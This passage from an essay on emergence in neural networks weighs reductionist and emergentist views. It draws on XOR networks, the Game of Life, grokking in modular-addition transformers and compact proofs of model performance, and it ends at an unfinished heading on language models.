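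Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of such emergence, consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be a given system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain apparently still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to this one but without consciousness seems logically coherent. He believes that a person's brain state fixes their conscious state, but only because of additional laws of nature, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

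Chalmers discusses emergent behaviour separately. It would require laws that take effect only when the parts reach some high-level configuration, so that the low-level laws would no longer fully predict what happens. He finds nothing incoherent in this but knows of no confirmed example. He suggests that the most likely candidate is measurement, under certain interpretations of quantum mechanics.

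In a 1990 note appended to the text, he lists networks of simple threshold units among his core examples of emergence. He remarks that the emergent properties in all of these examples can be deduced from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty". He does not count XOR as a good example, because its properties follow so obviously from those of its parts. So although he is a prominent defender of strong emergence, he does not think that a network's abilities are a case of it.

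### Properties alone, or properties and relations

The view opposite to Chalmers's probably seems plausible to some people because "reducible to the components" has two readings, which Cosma Shalizi separates in his notebook entry *Emergent Properties*. It can mean reducible to the properties of the components alone, or to those properties together with the relations between the components.

In the first sense of "emergent", XOR is irreducible to the units, because the same three units compute a different function when they are connected differently. If x1 and x2 go to the hidden unit h1 and to the former output unit, and those two pass their results to h2, the network outputs 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. So you can't tell which function the network computes by studying the unconnected units.

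The pressure of a gas is irreducible in the same way. The same molecules moving at the same speeds exert twice the pressure in a box with half the volume, and the volume of the box is not a property of any molecule. Shalizi accepts that such emergent properties exist but asks why that should matter. He says reductionists don't deny that things interact; they spend much of their time working out how.

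On the second reading, a property is emergent if it does not follow from the parts' properties and relations. A single such property would refute universal reductionism, but Shalizi doesn't see how anyone could show that one exists. A failed attempt to deduce a property shows only that nobody has deduced it so far.

Broad's view belongs with the second reading. He thinks that someone who knew the proportions and arrangement of the parts might still be unable to deduce the properties of the whole. To show that a network's abilities are irreducible in his sense, one therefore has to show more than that they don't follow from a set of unconnected neurons.

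### What weights, wiring and input imply

For a network's behaviour, an argument from the way networks work settles the matter on the second reading.

1. Each unit's output is a known function of its inputs.
2. The wiring specifies which inputs each unit receives.
3. A forward pass consists of applying these functions in the order that the wiring sets. If the layers compute F1, F2 and so on up to Fn, the network turns an input x into Fn(... F2(F1(x))).
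4. Anyone who has the functions, the wiring and the input can therefore calculate the output in a finite number of steps.
5. To have an ability such as adding two-digit numbers is to give the right outputs for a range of inputs.
6. So the weights, biases, activation functions and wiring imply whether the network has the ability.

The whole XOR network is one such composition:

output = step(step(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − step(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − 0.5)

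The first three premises describe how people build these systems. Attention heads multiply activities with one another as well as taking weighted sums, but those operations are known functions too. One can treat the random numbers used to choose tokens as another input. Because computers round their results, a complete description must also include the order in which the chip does its sums. In ordinary double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

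The fourth premise doesn't imply that the calculation is feasible. There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a computer can check them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could check an ability such as translating French on every possible input. Broad considered such obstacles trivial for the logical question, and he introduced the archangel to set them aside.

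The fifth premise restricts the argument to abilities that consist in input–output behaviour, which excludes consciousness. If a network had experiences, a complete record of its activity might leave them out, just as the archangel's knowledge of ammonia leaves out its smell. The argument gives no reason to think that any network is conscious or that none is. Even if a network had strongly emergent consciousness, its translations would still be reducible, since they would follow from the weights.

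The argument also leaves questions about meaning open. In the XOR network, 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". If one swaps these labels for both inputs and output, the same network computes the opposite function, giving "true" exactly when its inputs agree. The weights do not determine which labelling is correct. If meaning depends on what a system's states refer to in the world, as some philosophers hold, then the network alone is not enough to determine it. But depending on something outside the network would not by itself make meaning irreducible to the components and everything they are related to.

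Finally, an output can be derived from the components without being explained. Someone may follow the billions of multiplications that lead a model to answer "62" and still not know which of them mattered. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that this gap between deriving and explaining is permanent. If human-readable rules could fully describe a large language model (LLM), they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from if–then rules. Because expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist.

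This is not a strong argument, since other rules might succeed where the ones people wrote failed. Even if Cheng is right, the conclusion applies only to rules that a person could read. The weights are a complete set of instructions for producing the model's outputs, and Cheng agrees that people understand the mathematics of every step, so a capability can be unexplainable in Cheng's sense and still be derivable.

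### Havlík's case for irreducibility

The fullest recent defence of irreducibility for deep networks is *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* by Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He agrees that a neuron does nothing mysterious and that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. But he concludes that one cannot deduce a model's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and that networks resemble the complex systems of physics, chemistry and biology in this respect.

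One of Havlík's arguments is about sensitivity. He cites a 2021 experiment in which Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training could have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He compares this to the weather, where a tiny difference in today's conditions can lead to a very different forecast.

A sequence can be highly sensitive to its starting value and still be derivable step by step. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by 10⁻¹⁰, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 33 steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Yet each number still follows from the one before by simple arithmetic. Stephan, who uses a formula of the same family, concludes that chaos can make a new structure unpredictable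 without making its properties irreducible.

The experiment also concerns the weights before training, so it is relevant to which trained network results, but not to whether that network's abilities follow from its final weights. If changing one weight can alter the whole result, the result depends on the weights.

Havlík also claims that the two levels are "symmetrically irreducible". He argues that there is no analytical way to infer what the model can do from knowledge of every neuron, or to infer what the neurons do from the model's abilities. He makes the same claim about a model's abilities and its training data. He seems to mean that no formula gives the answer without going through the units one by one. That may well be true of large networks. But it doesn't rule out a derivation that goes through every unit, such as the XOR table.

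A network's weights and wiring determine its behaviour, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. Shalizi argues that saying a higher-level property supervenes on lower-level ones just means that it is a function of them, and a function can give the same value for different inputs. Nobody can work out the positions of a gas's molecules from its pressure, but this has never been an objection to deriving the pressure from the molecules.

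The training data help determine a network's weights, along with the starting values and the training procedure, but they are not components of the network. The fact that nobody can infer a model's abilities from the data alone therefore doesn't show that those abilities are irreducible to the components.

Havlík goes further on mechanistic explanation, which aims to show what the parts of a model do and how they produce its behaviour. His example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to handle new ones correctly. Li and colleagues studied this delay in a large language model and found that the routes training examples take through the network go from random to more structured and shared. They offered this as a mechanistic explanation. Havlík replies that such work can describe the parts in more detail, but there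 is no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce the ability from a description of every neuron's activity.

This is a claim of irreducibility in the full sense, but he bases it on complexity, which would prevent people from carrying out the deduction but not Broad's archangel. The phrase "each neuron's activity" may also make the claim sound more plausible. A record of what the neurons did on one occasion does not imply what the network would do with other inputs, but a description of their weights and connections does.

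He is more persuasive about what such explanations lack. An account of the routes through a network during training may leave out much of what we want to know about the finished ability. That is a reason to look for a better explanation, but it isn't evidence that the ability can't be derived from the parts.

His remaining argument is an analogy with physics. He notes that it is still debated whether the laws of thermodynamics reduce to the motion of molecules, because the derivations rely on approximations and on facts that physicists know only from large-scale experiments. He expects the relation between micro and macro levels to be similar in many fields, including neural networks. But physicists have to discover how molecules behave, whereas the rules for artificial neurons are exact and fully known, so researchers can calculate a network's output from them without measuring the network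 as a whole. The analogy fits better for general regularities, such as how performance improves with size, which nobody has yet fully derived from the behaviour of the units.

Havlík concludes that the abilities of neural networks must be emergent because neurons together create abilities that none of them has alone, which satisfies what he calls the universal principle of emergence. He is right if "emergent" means absent from every unit. But the XOR network satisfies the same principle, and its ability follows from three lines of arithmetic. His evidence shows that the abilities of large networks are absent from single neurons and very hard to predict, but it does not show that they are irreducible.

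### One ability in many networks

There is a better argument for irreducibility, which doesn't dispute that each network's behaviour follows from its weights. It starts from the fact that very different networks can have the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A second XOR network illustrates it:

h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)

output = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

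One hidden unit is active when only x1 is on, the other when only x2 is on, and the output unit gives 1 if either hidden unit is active.

| x1, x2 | Hidden units of the original network | Hidden units of the new network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are on, both hidden units are active in the original network and neither is active in the new one. The new network computes XOR without the original arrangement, so computing XOR cannot be the same thing as having that arrangement. In the 1960s and 1970s Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor applied this reasoning to minds. Just as the same program can run on different hardware, the same type of mental state might occur in differently built brains.

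Havlík's evidence about sensitivity is more useful here than in his own argument. If a tiny change before training leads to a network as different as a completely new start would, then training can produce many different networks. Engineers routinely train a model from several random starts and find that the resulting networks have much the same abilities. An ability therefore can't consist in one particular arrangement of weights.

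A reductionist can reply that one can still derive the ability in each network separately. The ability would then consist in having any one of the arrangements that work. But the list of such arrangements has no obvious end, and they may have nothing in common except the behaviour they produce. One can explain why both XOR networks give 0 when both inputs are on by describing the hidden units of each, or by saying that both networks compute XOR. Only the second explanation also applies to a third XOR network that nobody has examined yet.

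Multiple realisability is therefore a good reason not to identify an ability with any particular arrangement of units, and to keep talking about abilities in explanations, but it does not stop us from deriving the ability from the units. Chalmers considered defining emergence as "deducible but not reducible" for much the same reason, since learning and memory could exist even in a universe without protons and electrons. He was not satisfied with this definition, because "reducible" is almost as murky as "emergent" and because it would include cases that few people think of as emergence (XOR would be one).

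### Does the ability do anything?

If an ability is distinct from every arrangement of units, one can ask whether it ever causes anything. Kim's exclusion argument is a challenge to anyone who thinks that it does. The Stanford entry presents the argument as a conflict between five premises and a sixth claim, that effects do not regularly have two complete and separate causes:

1. Emergent properties supervene on lower-level ones.
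2. They are real.
3. They have effects.
4. They are distinct from the lower-level properties.
5. Every lower-level effect has a wholly lower-level cause.

Suppose a model is adding 27 and 35, and one of its layers represents the carry from 7 + 5. This higher-level state supervenes on the activity of certain units. It seems to cause a second higher-level state, the setting of the tens digit to 6 rather than 5, which supervenes on activity in the next layer. By premise 5, that activity already has a complete cause in the earlier units and the weights. Whatever produces the activity also produces the higher-level state that supervenes on it. The carry state is then a second complete cause of something that already has one, as if two people had independently thrown stones and hit a target at the same instant.

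The same problem arises if the carry acts directly on the units of the next layer, which would be downward causation, because those units also already have a complete cause. Kim could not believe that every higher-level effect has two causes, so he gave up premise 4 and concluded that the higher-level property is not distinct from the lower-level one.

Strong emergentists usually reject premise 5 instead. Whether the premise holds for brains is an open empirical question, but in a neural network it describes how the engineers designed the system. The non-reductive replies keep all five premises and deny that the two causes compete.

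Cynthia and Graham Macdonald proposed one of these replies in the 1980s and 1990s. They argue that every occurrence of a higher-level property is also an occurrence of a lower-level one, although the two properties differ. Registering the carry on this occasion is the same event as this activity in these units, so there is only one cause. In another network, registering a carry would be some other activity. Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, also use an account of mental causation to answer the charge that downward causation makes emergentism incoherent.

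Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson reply that the higher-level property has some of the lower-level property's causal powers and no others. Having fewer powers can make the higher-level property the better candidate for a cause. If a thirsty person's neurons had been in a slightly different state, the person would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the glass. Similarly, the output of the original XOR network depends much more on what h2 detects than on h2's exact bias. A small change to the bias doesn't affect the output, but stopping h2 from detecting that both inputs are on does.

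Reductionists and strong emergentists both object that these replies posit more entities than necessary. If the lower-level facts determine everything, "registering a carry" may just be a convenient name for a pattern among the units, and need not be counted as a separate thing. Resolving this objection would not change what anyone should expect a network to do, because Kim and his non-reductive critics would calculate the same output from the same weights for every input.

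## Emergent as derivable only by running the system

Anyone with enough time can calculate what a network will do from its weights and wiring. In the simulation sense, a behavior is "emergent" if the only way to derive it is to run the system step by step. A formula lets us calculate a falling stone's position after ten seconds without working out its earlier positions, but some systems seem to allow no such shortcut.

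Bedau's definition of weak emergence, from 1997, picks out properties of such systems. He considers a macrostate P of a system S whose parts follow a rule D, and calls P weakly emergent if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The terms need some explanation:

- A macrostate consists entirely in the states and arrangement of the parts, so it brings none of the extra powers that O'Connor had in mind.
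- The rule D, or microdynamic, determines how each part changes from one moment to the next, usually in response to its neighbours.
- The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside or happens by chance. A random event is therefore one of the inputs to the derivation.
- "Can be derived" separates weak emergence from Broad's kind, for which no derivation exists.
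- "Only by simulation" means that every possible derivation applies the rule again and again, as the system itself does.

### Five cells and 1,103 steps

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

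The R pentomino is a pattern of five living cells:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| dead | alive | alive |
| alive | alive | dead |
| dead | alive | dead |

The cell in the middle has four living neighbours, so it dies. The other four survive, and the dead cells in the top left and bottom left corners each have three living neighbours and come alive. The pattern now has six cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it goes on growing for ever is to keep applying the rule. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles down, leaving stationary and blinking shapes in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

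Other questions about such grids have quick answers. A square block of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Bedau also describes a simpler rule in his later paper, under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps, so we can calculate that there will be 2,001² living cells after 1,000 steps without running the system. Growth under this rule is therefore not weakly emergent, although the system's parts are just as simple as Conway's.

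Bedau insists that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and not on human limitations. He imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that calculates far faster than any person and never makes a mistake. It would still have to simulate the R pentomino to derive its halt. If someone discovered a shortcut tomorrow, that would show that the halt had never been weakly emergent.

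This makes weak emergence very hard to establish. Bedau says he knows of no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation, and he relies on the evidence that nobody has found another way. He also points out that one can build a general-purpose computer inside the Game of Life. Because the halting problem is undecidable for such computers, no single method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. But this doesn't show that any particular pattern requires simulation, and plenty of patterns don't.

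The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no way of calculating its behaviour is essentially simpler than running the system. Bedau treats this as the same idea as weak emergence.

The physicist Philip Anderson made a related point in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same simple fundamental laws, but denied that we can therefore reconstruct the universe from them. His claim is about what scientists can do, so it would still be true if there were a shortcut that nobody could ever find. Such a shortcut would refute a claim of weak emergence.

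### One forward pass, a long text and a training run

One might want to derive at least three things about a language model: the output of a single forward pass given the weights, a long text that the model generates, and the trained weights given the training data and starting weights.

A forward pass is short and goes through the same number of layers for every input, so it has no long history to follow, unlike the R pentomino. Going through the layers is a simulation in Bedau's sense, but for the XOR network it takes only three applications of the step rule, and it seems to matter little whether two would be enough. Some networks allow short cuts. If no activation function separates two layers, one can multiply their weights in advance and replace both layers with one, just as doubling and then tripling a number is the same as multiplying it by six. An activation function blocks this short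 cut, but a given network may still have others.

An ability is a fact about many forward passes. In a footnote, Bedau extends weak emergence to laws that one can derive only by simulating a system from many different starting conditions. So whether an ability is weakly emergent depends on whether one can derive it without running the network on every relevant input.

A long text is more like the Game of Life. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so the thousandth token depends on the 999 before it. Generating those tokens is plausibly the only general way to derive the exact thousandth token, but this too is unproven. The halting problem doesn't prove it, because that result assumes unlimited memory, and a model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible inputs. If a model always picks the most probable token, sees only the last token and has a vocabulary of 50,000,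 it must repeat a token within 50,001 steps and then loop. One could work out the trillionth token from where the loop starts and how long it is, without generating the rest. If the model sees the last 1,000 tokens instead, it must also eventually loop if it keeps going, but it has so many possible inputs that this may not happen in any useful time.

Training is the most promising case for weak emergence. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and the sensitivity to starting weights that Havlík cites makes approximate methods unlikely to give the exact result. But gradient descent does not always require simulation. Suppose a model has one weight w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, and starts at w = 0. The rate of change of the loss is 2(w − 3), so each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. After t steps the weight is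 exactly 3 − 3 × 0.8ᵗ, which can be calculated without working through the earlier steps. No comparable formula is known for the weights of a large network, but nobody has shown that there cannot be one. A less detailed result, such as which algorithm the network will learn, might be much easier to derive than the exact weights.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a good test because researchers know how some networks do it. In modular addition, one adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 is 2.

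Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Their main network had a single layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had first reported this effect, called grokking, in 2022.

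The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activity. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. For a modulus P, it uses several frequencies w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number, and does the following:

1. The first weights turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

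cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from the different frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine of zero is 1, the largest value a cosine can have, so the correct answer gets the highest score. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the network gets the remainder without a separate division step.

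Take a modulus of 7, one frequency with k = 1, and the sum 5 + 4. The angle w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine of 5w are −0.22 and −0.97, and those of 4w are −0.90 and −0.43. The formulas in step 2 then give

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, because 9w is 2w plus a full turn. Step 3 gives these scores:

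| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The answer is 2, which is what remains when one divides 9 by 7.

With a modulus of 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the two answers next to it 0.998, so a small error could change the result. Using several frequencies widens the gap. The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

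Nanda and colleagues support this account with several kinds of evidence:

- The activity throughout the network rises and falls periodically as the inputs change, and only a few frequencies matter in the weights.
- The output weights consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. What is left over has less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole.
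- When the researchers read the neurons' activity along these ten directions, the expected sine or cosine of the sum explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

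The last result is the most convincing because it comes from changing the network, not only from finding a pattern in it. If the five frequencies were just a by-product of some other method, removing that method should have made the network perform worse.

The ability to add may still be weakly emergent. The algorithm lets people predict the network's answers without running it, but they have to know that the network follows the algorithm on every input. The researchers checked this partly by running the network on all 12,769 pairs. Bedau wouldn't accept such a check as part of a short-cut derivation, because he requires derivations to be exact and certain, and says that generalisations from observing the system play no part in them.

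Nanda and colleagues also did not explain how the layer of neurons produces the sines and cosines of the sum, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. Zhong and colleagues later described such a layer in related networks by trying every input. A description obtained this way is as long as the list of results it describes, so it provides no shortcut.

### What happened before the jump

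The same experiment also bears on whether one can derive a network's weights without running the training. From outside, the network seemed to learn nothing useful for thousands of passes and then suddenly learn to add. To see what was happening inside, Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved versions of the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well they did on the training data without those frequencies.

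For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the adding algorithm, but its answers to new sums did not improve. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped only then.

The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The adding algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so once it works, weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a memorising and a generalising part of the network, and hypothesises that the rest of the network has little effect on the loss in modular addition.

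So the jump was the visible end of a gradual process. But the researchers could measure that process only because they had already trained the network and so knew which five frequencies it ended up using. They also say they could not predict when the jump would come. Their work explains grokking well after the fact, but it doesn't remove the need to train the network.

### Proofs that need fewer calculations

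To show that an ability isn't weakly emergent, one needs a derivation from the weights that is certain and shorter than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such derivations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, an even simpler task than modular addition. Each network had one attention head and no ordinary neurons. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

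The networks' method is easy to describe. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and it copies what it attends to, so it mostly copies the largest number.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a figure. The other is a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. At one extreme, the program can always return zero, which is quick and useless. At the other, it can run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and return the exact accuracy. The researchers tried 102 strategies, including these:

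| Strategy | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat more of the parts separately | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first. It relies on the fact that an attention head produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 3, 50, 12, 7. The researchers prove that if the network is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 7 and otherwise uses only 3 or only 12, it must also be right on the inputs that mix 3 and 12, so those don't need to be checked.

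The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use the worst case for each part separately. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the correct answer's lead in case A and subtracts 1 in case B, while another part does the reverse. The lead is 2 in both cases. A proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for both subtracting 1 at once, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. Knowing how the parts work together excludes some of these combinations that never occur, so a better explanation of the network can give a better guarantee for the same amount of calculation.

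Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this across their networks. Some of their proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, and these proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to true. But the errors from what the explanation leaves out can also add up. When the researchers simplified several sets of weights separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

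The results make it hard to give a single verdict on whether the ability is weakly emergent. One can derive, without trying every input, that a network is right at least 95 per cent of the time. But only the exhaustive method gave the exact figure of 99.92 per cent, though a better proof might still be found. In his later paper, Bedau accepts that derivability without simulation comes in degrees. This seems the best way to describe the case, because a less exact specification of the ability takes less running to derive.

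Later work has used the method to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a good one should give a strong guarantee and a short proof. But the early proofs took a lot of work because people had to write a new one for each model and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but finds features that extend across several layers of a network. The paper shows how one could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, and applies the idea to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It obtains non-vacuous guarantees for single layers of neurons, but the guarantee for the whole model is still vacuous, which means it rules nothing out.

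The reason is again that errors grow. The proof has to allow for each layer magnifying the error from the layer before and adding its own. If each layer can at most double the error and adds 0.01, the proof must allow for an error of about 10 after ten layers. Part of each layer's own error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps helped. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full crosscoder achieved, compared with 10 per cent without this training. Even so, nobody has a useful proof of this kind for an entire language model, so the short cut has not yet been shown to work for the abilities of large models.

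### Is weak emergence just ignorance?

Jessica Wilson objects that weak emergence is a fact about knowledge, not about the world. She argues that if a macrostate is nothing over and above the parts and what they do, then the difficulty of deriving it doesn't make it a distinct thing. Calling it emergent would only describe how hard it is for someone to predict.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, replies that some limits on knowledge have their source in the world. Georg Cantor proved that nobody, however clever, can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and people conclude that no such pairing exists. In the same way, if no possible observer has a shortcut derivation, that is a fact about the system. She also cites Alan Baker's comparison with irrational numbers. Mathematicians define them as numbers that one cannot write as a fraction of whole numbers, but the definition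 describes a property of the numbers, not a limit on people's abilities.

Berenstain thinks Bedau's definition needs a further condition, because it counts random disorder as emergent if one can derive it only by simulation. She requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. A grid of 144 cells in a regular pattern passes this test, and a completely random one fails. She measures compressibility by the state's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so that the measure doesn't depend on what people find interesting.

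This measure excludes less than she wants. A short program can contain Conway's rule, a small starting pattern and the number of steps to run. That program produces the state of the grid after a million steps, so the state is compressible however random it looks. Her condition excludes disorder only if it was there at the start or came from outside.

Bedau also separates the interesting cases by whether other arrangements of cells would have produced a similar result. Imagine a messy pattern in the Game of Life that happens to send out six small moving shapes, called gliders, in an even stream. The only explanation is the history of all the cells involved, and Bedau agrees that emergence here is merely a matter of what people can follow. Now imagine that the stream comes from a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders at regular intervals. Many different arrangements of cells are glider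 guns, and any of them would have produced a similar stream. Bedau concludes that this regularity is part of the world, even though each gun is nothing more than its cells.

Wilson could accept all this and still deny that the gun is anything beyond its cells. Bedau wouldn't disagree, since he says weak emergence is compatible with reduction in that sense. The two differ mainly over whether an objective pattern is enough to make emergence more than a matter of knowledge. Berenstain and Baker have the stronger case on the narrower question, because the existence of a short cut doesn't depend on who is looking for it.

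But Cantor had a proof, and nobody has one for the R pentomino or for the abilities of a trained network. Without a proof, the claim that an ability can be derived "only by simulation" may just mean that nobody has found another way yet. In 2022, someone might have made this claim about a network that adds modulo 113. A year later, researchers could predict its answers with a few sines and cosines.

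## Emergent as allowing a simpler description

Sines and cosines predict how a network adds modulo 113 without the need to run the network, which counts against calling its ability emergent in the simulation sense. In the effective-description sense, they are evidence of emergence, because a few higher-level variables predict the answers without most of the low-level detail. Engineers likewise design pumps in terms of pressure and flow, without mentioning molecules. On this view, an ability can be reduced to the parts and still be emergent, and the reduction may even explain why the simpler description works.

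### Deducing something new

*Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) argues that emergence and reduction often occur together. Butterfield calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, such as the system's parts. He treats reduction as essentially deduction, so a theory reduces to a more detailed one if its claims follow from the detailed theory, given suitable definitions linking the two vocabularies. Emergence and reduction then seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises and so seems unable to produce anything novel. Mill relied on much the same thought in his argument about the tongue.

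Butterfield's answer is to take a limit first and then do the deduction. One of his four examples is a roulette wheel that the mathematician Henri Poincaré analysed. Suppose a wheel has N red arcs and N black ones, all equally wide, which alternate and start with red. Suppose also that the spin is biased, so that the ball stops within the first fraction x of the circle with probability x². Adding up the probabilities for the red arcs gives

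P(red) = ½ − 1/(4N)

With one arc of each colour, red comes up 25 per cent of the time. With 10 of each it comes up 47.5 per cent, and with 100 of each, 49.75 per cent. In the limit, the two colours have exactly equal chances. This equality is novel, because no finite wheel with this bias has it, and robust, because any other smooth bias leads to the same limit. Yet the equality follows by arithmetic from the bias and the layout of the wheel.

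Nobody could build a wheel with infinitely many arcs, and Butterfield denies that such limits are physically real. But he says a weaker kind of emergence appears before the limit. On a wheel with 100 arcs of each colour, red and black are already nearly equally likely for a wide range of spins.

Mathematical limits suit physics better than they suit a network of fixed size. But if we compare the system with its parts, the XOR network is an example of emergence that involves no limit. The function it computes is novel relative to any single unit, survives small changes to the biases, and can be deduced from the weights and wiring.

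Butterfield calls supervenience a red herring. The chance of red supervenes on the details of the wheel and the spin, but this doesn't explain why so many different spins give nearly the same chance. A companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), argues that emergence and supervenience can each occur without the other.

### One number for a cubic centimetre of argon

"Novel" and "robust" are matters of judgement. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, offer a definition that one can calculate with. A set of higher-level variables emerges from a set of lower-level ones if it meets two requirements:

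- The higher-level variables are a coarse-graining of the lower-level ones, which means that they are a function of them and leave out some of the detail.
- One can predict the higher-level variables more efficiently than the lower-level ones.

Efficiency here is the fraction of the information in a system's present state that is relevant to its future. A bit, the unit of information, is the amount one learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

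Shalizi and Moore work this out for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. The only large-scale quantity that still fluctuates is the internal energy, which takes 33.3 bits to specify. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, so 28.9 bits are useful for predicting the next value, which gives an efficiency of 28.9/33.3, or 0.87. A complete description of the atoms takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them are still useful a nanosecond later, so its efficiency is 0.5. Over a millisecond, which is a million times longer, its efficiency would be close to zero.

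The complete description contains far more predictive information in total, so the higher-level description is better only in relation to its cost.

This definition requires reduction, because the higher-level variables must be a function of the lower-level ones. A coarse-graining can also fail, because leaving out the wrong details can make prediction less efficient, which the physicist James Crutchfield calls submergence. People choose which quantities to predict, but the system's dynamics determine which variables predict them best.

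### Five conditions for a language model

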